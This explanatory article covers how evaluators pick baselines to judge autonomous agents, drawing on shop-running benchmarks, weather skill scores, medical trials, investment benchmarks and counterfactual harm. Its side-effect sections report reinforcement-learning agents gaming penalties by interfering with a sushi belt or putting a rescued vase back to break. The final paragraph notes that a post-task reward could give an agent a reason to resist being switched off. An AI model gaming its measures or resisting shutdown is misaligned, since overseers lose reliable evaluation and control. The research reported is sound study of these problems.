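# Choosing counterfactual baselines for judging autonomous agents in open-ended environments

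## What a baseline is, and how it can change the verdict

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. Evaluators give an agent a task, such as running a shop or trading shares, and record the result. That result alone rarely shows whether the agent did well. A trading agent that loses five percent in a month when the whole market falls by twenty percent may have traded skilfully, and a shop agent that doubles its money may have stocked something anybody could have sold. To judge the agent, an evaluator has to compare its result with what some other course of action would have produced in the same circumstances. That other course of action is the baseline. There is usually more than one reasonable baseline, and the verdict on the agent can depend on which one the evaluator chooses.

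In late 2026, Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses, had three leading AI models start five businesses each with real money, in a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. All fifteen businesses lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business began with $1,000, and that the average loss was $89 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. With the other models as the baseline, Astra won, although it sold nothing and Fable made eleven of the twelve sales. With an untouched bank account as the baseline, all three models failed, and Astra failed by the least because it came closest to doing nothing. That baseline is harsh for a three-day-old business, since a new shop run by a person would quite likely lose money in its first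 three days too. A human baseline was available for one part of the job, turning advertising clicks into purchases. Fable did this with 1.7 percent of clicks, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business.

### The terms, and the difference between two results

The environment is everything outside the agent that the agent affects and gets information from. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates an environment around a vending machine, with wholesalers who answer emails, customers who respond to prices, and a daily fee. The agent in this test is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act by itself in a loop. The model reads the recent history, calls a tool (such as one to send an email, check the balance, or wait for the next day), receives the result, and repeats.

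A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each situation. The agent, a ten-line program and a human shopkeeper all follow policies, even if the shopkeeper could never write hers down. A baseline is a policy that the evaluator picks for comparison. The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same situation if someone had followed the baseline instead of the agent's policy.

Nobody ever observes the counterfactual for the same shop in the same week, because the agent was running the shop that week. Evaluators have to estimate it, for instance by running the baseline in a fresh copy of a simulation. The comparison they are after is

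difference = E[result | agent] − E[result | baseline]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs from the same starting conditions. A positive difference favours the agent, provided that a higher result is better.

Single runs can mislead badly. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times from a starting balance of $500 and scored it by its final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that early-2025 test, averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. Their human baseline was one person who had never seen the task and finished with $844 after five hours. The model therefore beat the person by $1,374 on average, but an evaluator who saw only its worst run would have reported that it finished $368 behind. The person's $844 also comes from a single run, and a second novice might have finished with a very different amount.

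Five candidates for the baseline come up again and again:

- Inaction means that the agent takes no action, or that nobody deploys it in the first place, and those two can come apart.
- Passive holding, which comes from finance, means buying a fixed portfolio at the start and leaving it alone.
- A random policy draws each action by chance from the permitted ones.
- A scripted bot is a fixed program of hand-written rules that does the task without a learned model.
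- A human baseline is the measured result of specified people on the same task under stated conditions.

The right baseline depends on the question the evaluation has to answer, and baselines vary widely in how hard they are to beat. When *RuleSmith* (2026) matched two small language models against a player that chose uniformly at random among the legal moves of a strategy game, the language models won every game. This shows that they were playing the game in some meaningful sense, but it shows very little about how well they played.

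### What open-endedness changes

Open-ended tasks have no top mark to serve as a baseline, as exams do. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year, and ranks models by their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, which looks superb compared with the starting money because it is 31 times as much. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, and Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. This estimate is less certain than a person's measured score, but it sets a far more demanding baseline than the $844 novice in the first version.

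The environment also changes without the agent. In the simulated year, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and demand shifts with season and weather. The location costs $2 a day whatever happens, so an owner who started with $500 and did nothing would run out of money in 250 days, and the run would end in bankruptcy soon afterwards. An agent can therefore do better than inaction without finishing above its starting balance, for example by ending the year with $300.

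An agent also affects its surroundings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models that first ran shops alone and then competed at one location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in competition. Grok 4.7 fell from $10,537 to $7,930 and Claude Opus 5.5 from $9,235 to $8,094. Competitors react to each other's prices, so the rivals would have charged different prices if they had faced the baseline instead of the agent. An evaluator therefore has to run the baseline against live rivals and cannot replay the prices saved from the agent's run.

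A run can also be very long. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a machine that Andon Labs installed at Anthropic's San Francisco office grew within about a year into agent-run stores and cafes. A year of trading in one place yields one observation of the agent and none of any baseline. Both expected values in the formula must then be assumed, or estimated from a simulation that may not be accurate enough.

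### Putting the difference on a scale

A difference in dollars cannot be averaged with a difference in game points. The usual remedy is the normalized score, which places the agent's result on a scale with two fixed points:

normalized score = (agent − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

An agent scores 0 if it matches the lower reference and 1 if it matches the upper reference. Scores can go below 0 or above 1.

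Weather forecasters have long used the same construction, which they call a skill score. The upper reference is a perfect forecast, and the lower one is a forecast that takes no skill to make. An early dispute showed that the lower reference can decide the verdict. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published results from a trial in which he had forecast tornadoes for 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the quarrel that followed. Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right more often, 98.2 percent of the time. Always answering "no" is a null strategy, a baseline policy meant to contain none of the skill under test.

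But Finley plainly knew something about when tornadoes would occur. Of his 100 tornado warnings, 28 came true, while 100 warnings issued at random would have hit about two of the season's 51 recorded tornadoes. In the formula, the result is the number of correct forecasts, and a perfect score is 2,803. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would expect 2,655.6 correct forecasts, which gives Finley a skill of (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6), or 0.36. Always forecasting "no" would get 2,752 correct, which gives him a skill of (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations. The negative score is partly due to the measure, since counting correct forecasts treats a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm, and few people would want a forecaster who never warns.

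Later forecasters mostly settled on two naive references: climatology, which is the long-term average for the place and season, and persistence, which assumes that conditions will stay as they are. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, compared the two and showed when each is more accurate. He reported general agreement that the most accurate naive method should serve as the reference. He also showed that a weighted mix of the two is more accurate than either alone, so forecasts judged against it get lower skill scores. Researchers had known about the mix for some thirty years, but it had had little effect on practice.

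A small data set shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, lists ten days of temperature forecasts and readings, and in one example supposes a long-term average of 14 °C. Nine of the days have a previous day's reading, which persistence needs. If the measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, a perfect forecast scores 0, so the skill score becomes 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the reference's error. Over those nine days, the forecasts have a skill of 0.77 against climatology and 0.74 against persistence, but only 0.61 against an equal-weight average of the two. Nine days are far too few to rate a forecaster, but here a slightly better reference lowers the measured skill by about a fifth. The same guide warns that random chance, the easiest reference to compute, is usually not the best one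 in meteorology.

Agent research arrived at the formula through video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which turned Atari games into a test bed for general agents, first tried dividing each agent's score by the score of random play. In the game Freeway, random play scores close to 0, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 points turned into thousands. The paper then scaled scores to a range whose two ends came from 37 simple baseline agents. Human players were another natural candidate but had problems of their own. The later convention still puts random play at the bottom and a human at the top. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard reading, in which 1 means human-level performance and anything higher suggests superhuman ability. For simulated robot bodies, which have no human score, *ANO* (2026) instead uses the score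 of an older learning algorithm as the upper reference.

An open-ended task such as running a shop has no perfect result to set the upper end of the scale, as a perfect forecast does for weather. The upper reference is therefore another baseline that somebody chose, and a score of 1 means only that the agent did as well as that baseline.

The gap between the two reference scores also matters. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the fixed reference scores that much of the field shares. Random play scores 0.1 in Boxing and 1.7 in Breakout, while the professional human scores 12.1 and 30.5. A 12-point lead therefore equals 1.0 on the normalized scale in Boxing but 0.42 in Breakout. Within a single game, the choice of references doesn't change the ranking of agents, as long as the upper reference is higher than the lower one. But in an average over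 many games, an agent that does especially well where the human lead over random play is small can rank above one that is better elsewhere.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent runs a small shop for a fixed period and ends with 1,150. All figures here are invented, and each stands for an average over many runs.

| Baseline | Baseline's result | Agent minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 700 | +450 |
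| Inaction | 1,000 | +150 |
| Person | 1,100 | +50 |
| Scripted bot | 1,200 | −50 |

With random action as the lower reference and the person as the upper one, the agent's normalized score is (1,150 − 700) / (1,100 − 700) = 1.125. With inaction as the lower reference, it is (1,150 − 1,000) / (1,100 − 1,000) = 1.5. Neither the agent's behavior nor the person's changed between the two calculations. The agent's lead of 50 over the person is an eighth of the first scale, which spans 400, and half of the second, which spans 100. Random action does so much damage in this shop that using it as the lower reference widens the scale and makes the lead look small.

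On either scale, a reader would conclude that the agent is better than a human, and it is better than this particular person. But a shop owner deciding what to install would do better with the script, which costs almost nothing to run and scores 1.25 on the first scale and 2.0 on the second.

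## Deciding which question the comparison must answer

A baseline can only be right or wrong for a particular question. In the invented shop, an owner deciding whether to keep paying a shopkeeper needs the comparison with the person, while an owner who could install either program needs the comparison with the script. People who argue about whether a baseline is fair often want different questions answered. Freedland, King and colleagues (2019) found the same in medicine. In *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*, their report for a panel that the US National Institutes of Health convened on what to compare treatments with, they found that disputes over the comparison are often really about the purpose of the trial.

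Six questions cover most evaluations of agents.

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Is deploying the agent better than the present state? | The same world without the agent |
| Should the agent replace something? | Current practice |
| Did the agent's decisions show skill? | A matched random policy |
| Does the test measure the skill at all? | Null strategies |
| How much does the agent add to a misuser's power? | The best tools already available to the misuser |
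| Does one component help? | The same agent without that component |

### From each question to its baseline

Even without the agent, prices move, staff learn, and some problems go away by themselves. Patients can also recover without treatment, so medical researchers compare treated patients with a group that gets no treatment or waits for it until the trial is over. Freedland and colleagues cite pooled analyses of trials for depression and social anxiety in which patients on a waiting list improved less than patients who got no treatment or a placebo. A therapy will therefore look better against a waiting list than against no treatment. Perhaps people who expect help soon put off helping themselves. A company that expects an agent next quarter may likewise stop repairing its old process, which would make the agent look better than it should.

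Current practice means whatever person, tool or process would do the work if nobody used the agent. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, hold that anyone who wants an AI system to take over a process must first compare it with the incumbent. They add that nobody may know how well the incumbent performs, especially if people have long assumed that it is safe. Current practice can also have two versions, the official one and the one people actually follow. Family doctors in the United States, for example, have a guideline for helping smokers quit, but many follow it only some of the time. Comparing a new program with what these doctors usually do shows what a clinic would gain by adding the program today. Comparing it with what they would do if they all followed the guideline is probably a harder test, and shows whether the program offers more than following the guideline consistently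 would. *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions* cites preliminary research in which comparison groups varied a great deal between trials and changed the size of the measured effects. A claim that an agent is better than current practice is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator describes that practice.

An evaluator can test whether an agent's decisions showed skill by comparing them with a matched random baseline, which keeps some of the agent's choices and randomizes the one under test. For example, the random forecaster issues tornado warnings exactly as often as Finley did, so Finley's lead over it measures how well he chose when and where to warn. For a trading agent, the evaluator might keep the date and size of every purchase and pick the stocks at random. Randomizing the dates too would change the question,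 because the agent could then beat the baseline through good timing or good stock picking.

A null strategy, such as always forecasting "no tornado", tests the measure. That strategy had a higher share of correct forecasts than Finley did, so this share is a poor measure of skill at predicting rare events. If an empty answer passes many of the tasks in a test, the evaluator should repair the test before ranking agents on it.

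In misuse cases, unlike the others, the alternatives that matter are those available to the misuser. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the human uplift trial, in which one group works with an AI model, a control group works without it, and researchers treat the difference in their results as evidence of what the model adds. In a trial from March 2026, Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley compared novices who had several leading models with novices who had only ordinary internet search, on tasks requiring biosecurity knowledge. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that internet search is the usual baseline in such studies, but that a comparison with other available models could be more useful for judging a particular release. Someone who can already download a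 capable model gains little from another that is equally good, and a comparison with search would not show this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

Evaluators should state the added risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

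To measure what a single component contributes, the baseline is the same agent without that component. Engineers call this comparison an ablation. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison for eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, a psychotherapy in which patients move their eyes while they recall distressing memories. At least 15 trials have compared the therapy with and without the eye movements, and Freedland and colleagues say that no other comparison would have suited the trials' purpose.

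In a trial of cognitive behavioral therapy for recurrent depression, researchers wanted to know how much of the benefit came from general factors such as attention, so they gave the control group education sessions about depression. But those sessions were 30 minutes shorter than the therapy sessions and had different content, and 73 percent of the control group completed at least 12 of the 16 sessions, compared with 87 percent of the therapy group. Any of these differences could have produced a gap in the results. An evaluator who replaces an agent's memory with a different kind of memory runs the same risk, because the result compares two designs instead of isolating what memory contributes.

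### How medical researchers choose

The panel agreed unanimously that what matters most in choosing a comparator is how well it fits the trial's main purpose. Researchers need an untreated group to test whether a treatment works at all, usual care or an established treatment to test whether it works better than a real alternative, and a placebo or a version with one ingredient missing to test why it works. A comparator that is ideal for one purpose is unlikely to be ideal for another.

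The panel also recommends that researchers first state the purpose, then choose the comparator that fits it best, and only then consider obstacles such as cost or ethics. If they can't get past an obstacle, they should reconsider the question before settling for a comparator that answers a different one. This advice is useful for testing agents because skilled human professionals are expensive and random policies are almost free. An evaluator who starts with the budget may end up showing that an agent beats chance when the client wanted to know whether it could do an employee's job.

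How strong the comparator should be depends partly on the stage of research. When a treatment is new, an overly strong comparator can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea before anyone has had time to improve it. Later, when clinics are deciding whether to adopt the treatment, a weak comparator can lead them to adopt something useless. Similarly, random play was a sensible opponent for small language models that were new to a strategy game, but it would be a poor one for a product on sale.

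Differences in effort also complicate comparisons. The panel imagines an established treatment of six sessions and a newer one of ten. If the newer treatment wins, critics can say that the older one would have done as well with four more sessions. The panel would still compare the two as clinics deliver them, because no patient receives a ten-session version of the older treatment. For agents, the same issue arises in deciding whether to impose a matched budget, which is the same limit on money, time, computation or attempts for agent and baseline. Matched budgets show which method uses its resources better. But someone choosing between two finished products needs to see how each performs with the resources it normally uses, with those resources reported beside the result.

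Freedland and colleagues are wary of adding a second comparator because a trial with three groups costs more, exposes more people to an experiment, and can produce results that nobody knows how to interpret. Cost and exposure are hardly concerns for a scripted bot in a simulation, but interpretation still is, because an evaluator with five baselines can usually find one that the agent beats. It therefore makes sense to name one baseline as primary and treat the others as checks.

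A developer who wants to show that an agent works at all can follow the panel's advice to fit the comparator to the purpose and still choose a very weak baseline. The buyer may need the comparison for a different purpose.

### What investors ask of a benchmark

Investors have long dealt with this conflict, because a fund manager judged against a benchmark has an interest in an easy one. The usual remedy is a list of seven criteria that a benchmark should meet, which Advisor Perspectives' *What Makes a Valid Benchmark?* (2014) briefly defines. Four of them apply well to agents. The benchmark must be specified before the evaluation period starts, and it must be appropriate to the manager's style or area of expertise. It must also be investable, meaning a client could buy and hold it, and its return must be measurable at reasonably frequent intervals.

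AnalystPrep's *Test of Benchmark Quality* credits the list to Bailey and Tierney in 1998, while The Spaulding Group's *Is it time to rethink the famed benchmark criteria* discusses it as the work of Bailey, Richards and Tierney in 2007. An earlier article, Bailey's *Evaluating Benchmark Quality* (1992), proposed a more statistical set of tests. For example, a good benchmark should contain a high proportion of the securities the manager holds, and the manager's lead over it should vary less than the manager's lead over the market. This second property is also useful for judging agents. A baseline that meets the same customers and bad weather as the agent shares much of its luck, so fewer runs are needed to show a real difference.

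Choosing the benchmark in advance guards against selective reporting. The benchmark should also be investable, which rules out hindsight. Last year's ten best shares would make a terrible benchmark because nobody could have known to buy them. The same objection applies to any baseline built with knowledge the agent lacked. Finally, the benchmark should be measurable. The *Vending-Bench 2* figure for what a strong human strategy could earn is an estimate, so it is a poor basis for claiming that an agent fell short of people by a precise amount.

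Few benchmarks meet all the criteria. The Spaulding Group says that market indexes fail at least one and that peer groups, which compare a manager with other managers, fail as many as six. A leaderboard of AI models is a peer group. Nobody knows beforehand which model will rank in the middle, and the whole group may perform badly, as in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. A leaderboard is the right comparison for a buyer who has already decided to use one of the listed models, but not for deciding whether to use any of them.

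"Appropriate" is the vaguest of the criteria and probably the most important. A manager who buys only small companies may beat an index of small companies but earn the client less than an ordinary fund would have. The manager has then shown skill compared with the index, even though the client made a poor choice compared with the ordinary fund. Reporting only one of these comparisons would be unfair to the manager or to the client.

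### Harm and the choice of a default

Evaluators also need to know whether an agent harmed anyone, and here the baseline carries moral weight. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, which whoever asks the question has to choose. In simple cases their definition amounts to

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − utility under the agent's action)]

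where utility is a number for how well off the affected person is. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. The expected benefit minus the expected harm then equals the ordinary difference between agent and baseline, with utility as the result.

Their main example shows why it helps to measure benefit and harm separately. Half of patients with a disease die without treatment. A gentle drug cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. A harsh drug cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either drug, 80 patients in 100 survive, 30 more than without treatment. But the gentle drug saves 30 people and kills nobody, while the harsh drug saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. Doctors prefer the gentle drug, and an evaluator who reports only the average difference can't explain why.

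The verdict depends heavily on the default. Suppose the guidelines require the gentle drug, but a doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. If the default is the drug, which would have given the patient a 60 percent chance of surviving, the expected harm is 0.6 of a life. If a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero. The two people's behavior and the outcome were the same, but their duties differed, and the definition accounts for a duty only if the default includes it.

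Richens and colleagues give a second example that is closer to an autonomous agent. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. Their default is to leave the investment alone. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers Alice's expected return. But if the default were to cancel the investment, leaving Alice's decision in place would count as harming her whenever the return fell below $80, which on these figures happens about 42 percent of the time. That seems absurd only because we think the choice was Alice's to make.

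Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to default actions altogether. If harm means doing worse than the default action, an agent that takes the default action can never harm anyone. Yet a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare and terrible allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, even if nobody is to blame. Richens and colleagues can answer that the right default here is no treatment, by which the doctor did harm the patient, but this means changing the default to fit the verdict we already wanted.

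Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves that person below this level and causes a worse outcome than some alternative action would have. This resolves the doctor case, but someone still has to set the level. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but in much of Europe merely fails to do the waiter a favor. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for setting the level and think reasonable people can disagree about it.

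In one hospital case, a system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do misses an operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. The family's baseline is reasonable for judging what happened to one patient, and the hospital's is reasonable for judging the policy across all patients.

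### Whether a low default excuses negligence

If we compare the doctor who ignored the guidelines with a doctor who does nothing, the harm disappears on paper. This matters in practice because AI companies sometimes choose the baseline they are judged against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that once a competitor has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards, relaxing their own adds little to the total risk. OpenAI also committed to staying more protective than the competitor.

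The reasoning is sound for one company and one release, provided that the company can judge the other model. Williams and colleagues doubt that it can, since companies struggle to evaluate even their own models. They also point out that some risks, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, regardless of what anyone else has released.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable over many releases. If, hypothetically, each release raised the risk by 2 percent over the one before, twenty releases would raise it by 49 percent, even though no single company's actions looked alarming. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes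 a related trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

A comparison with others can take good existing practice as its baseline instead of the laxest competitor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a principle from European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This baseline also moves, but it follows good practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. So a company or agent under judgment shouldn't set its own default, and where it has a duty, the default should be at least what the duty requires.

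Someone could object that this only exposes the problem. Every default assumes a view about what people owe one another, and a formula makes that view look like a measurement. The objection is correct but incomplete. Both groups of harm theorists accept that their definitions don't determine the default, and both consider this flexibility an advantage. They reply that once an evaluator has stated the default, other people can dispute it.

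In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer compares only the fence and the collision, and concludes that the car chose the better option. Bob considers a third option, that the car could have alerted him, and claims he would have swerved to safety. The formal analysis can't determine who is right, but it shows that they disagree about whether the third option was real, and evidence about Bob's driving could help settle that. That answer seems good enough to methodologists who publish their defaults, but it doesn't help a person who never sees them.

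Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer to rank options by expected utility because pairwise comparisons of harm can form a cycle. Their example uses three ways of handling tuberculosis, with outcomes scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects). No treatment gives a 1 in a sixth of cases and a 4 in the rest. Strong antibiotics give a 2 or a 5 equally often, and weak antibiotics give a 6 in a sixth of cases and a 3 in the rest. All three average 3.5. If these were the scores of three agents in independent runs, "strong" would beat "none" in 58 percent of pairings, "weak" would beat "strong" in 58 percent, and "none" would beat "weak" in 69 percent. An evaluator who counts wins against one baseline at a time could therefore keep recommending that each agent be replaced by another, without end. Ranking by average avoids this cycle but still requires a value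 judgment, since somebody has to decide how much worse death is than a drug-resistant infection. Calling an option harmful also still requires saying what it is worse than.

### A selection rule

These ideas combine into a rule that an evaluator can apply before running anything:

1. Name the decision that the evaluation will inform, and who will make it.
2. List the alternatives that this decision-maker could really choose.
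3. Take the best alternative available at comparable cost as the primary baseline.
4. Add null strategies as checks on the test and on luck.

The best alternative matters because beating a worse one gives nobody a reason to choose the agent. The cost condition is needed because a large team of experts would otherwise be the best alternative to almost anything. In the invented shop, an owner who can install the script should use it as the primary baseline, which puts the agent 50 behind. If the script isn't available, the person becomes the primary baseline and the agent is 50 ahead. If the person's 1,100 leaves out a wage of 200, that lead grows to 250, minus the cost of running the agent. Random action, at 700, is only a check. For a company deciding whether to release a model, the alternative is to withhold it, in which case misusers would use the best tools they can already get.

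The rule doesn't always give a single baseline. The family and the hospital face different decisions, so an evaluator who serves both needs two primary baselines. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which alternatives exist. It may also be impossible to measure time, money and results in the same units. If a script is cheap and mediocre while an expert is slow and excellent, the choice depends on how much time and money the decision-maker will spend for better results, and the evaluator should report both comparisons.

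Some questions don't involve a choice between alternatives. A researcher who only wants to know whether a trading agent can pick shares should use the matched random policy as the primary baseline, even though no investor would adopt it. When many small decisions add up, as with successive releases of AI models, the best current alternative is the right baseline for each decision, but it doesn't show their combined effect. A regulator who cares about the total needs a second baseline with a fixed date. For a danger that didn't exist before AI, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline risk is close to zero, and the regulator has to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

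## Defining inaction and random action as baselines

Inaction is surprisingly hard to define as a baseline. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent that only waits still pays the daily fee for its location, which reduces its $500 to $300 after 100 days. An owner who never deployed the agent might still have $500 because she never rented the location, or she might have hired somebody and made a profit. An evaluator might also compare the agent's final balance with its opening balance, which assumes that nothing would have changed without the agent. An agent that finishes with $400 does better than the agent that waits, but worse than the opening balance and any owner who kept her $500 or made a profit.

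So "doing nothing" can mean at least three things:

- Nobody deploys the agent, and people and other systems carry on without it.
- Somebody deploys the agent, and at every step it chooses an empty action, which researchers call a no-op.
- The world stays frozen in its starting state.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the first meaning. They want to design a powerful AI that changes the world very little, so they compare the world in which it runs with one in which it never turns on. To make the second world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. But they note that people would probably just try again if the signal failed. An evaluator who asks what would have happened if a company had not deployed its agent has a similar problem, because the company might have bought a competitor's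 agent a week later.

The first two meanings differ because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out. For example, an idle agent may hold a job that a person would otherwise be doing. In trading, doing nothing is also ambiguous because it can mean keeping cash or leaving a portfolio alone.

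### The starting state and the sushi belt

Much of the careful work on these definitions comes from research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an agent makes while doing its task. The agents in this research learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions and gradually come to prefer those that earn a high numerical reward. A designer can't list everything that an agent should leave alone, so researchers subtract a general penalty for changing the environment:

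total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state is from the baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This is a method for training, not evaluation, but an agent that learns to exploit a bad baseline exposes a flaw that would also lead an evaluator to score bad behavior well.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in small grid worlds, the simplest being the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Measured against the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent avoids a penalty by taking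 the dish away, which the researchers call interference.

They tried several versions of d. One of them, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

where R(x; s) is high if the agent can get from x to s easily, and 0 if it can't get there at all. On a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is interference, the agent scored 0 with this measure and the starting-state baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the safeguard made matters worse. A cruder measure, which only asked how hard it was to return to the baseline state, didn't cause interference. But this was because the starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did, which left the penalty stuck at its maximum.

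Before-and-after comparisons have the same flaw. If a company judged an office agent by how little the shared files had changed, the agent would get credit for blocking its colleagues' edits.

### Inaction and the vase belt

The second option is the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the run. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. With this baseline, every version of the penalty produced near-optimal behavior on the sushi belt.

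But the inaction baseline failed in another test. This time the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that rescues it is penalized at every later step for the difference. The agent does best by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The agent scored 0 with the usual version of relative reachability, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses avoided the problem, because the agent could always put the vase back and so wasn't penalized for taking it off.

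The third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, follows the agent's policy up to the previous step and replaces only its last action with a no-op. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and can't recover the penalty by undoing its work. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

| Baseline | Comparison | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
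|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Agent takes the sushi away | Vase stays safe |
| Inaction | No-ops since the start | Person eats the sushi | Agent puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | A no-op instead of the last action | Person eats the sushi | Vase stays safe |

The three baselines measure different things. Comparing the outcome with the starting state measures the total change, whoever caused it. The inaction baseline measures the effect of the agent's whole run, and the stepwise baseline measures the effect of a single action. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent achieved overall usually needs the inaction baseline, not the stepwise one. Offsetting arises because the penalty counts every difference from the baseline against the agent, including the rescue of the vase. If the evaluator measures how good each outcome is, the rescue counts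 in the agent's favor and the problem mostly disappears.

### What a step-by-step comparison misses

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. At the next step, the vase is falling whether or not the agent acts, so by the time it hits the ground, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts. They simulate the future once after the agent's action and once after a no-op, with the agent doing nothing afterward in either case, and compare the results. The vase breaks only in the simulation that follows the drop, so the agent receives a penalty for dropping it.

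Rollouts don't solve the whole problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The plain inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, because it compares the outcome with one where the agent never left the house and the vase is intact.

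Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did itself. We want the agent to close the door, because it only opened it to get to the shop. But we don't want it to put the vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was its task. The 2020 paper recommends going back to a baseline that runs from the start, and rewarding the agent in every state where its task remains done. The agent then keeps earning reward while the vase is safe, so it has no reason to put it back.

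Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects that occur after the task is complete. Many tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that allows useful offsetting and prevents the other kind.

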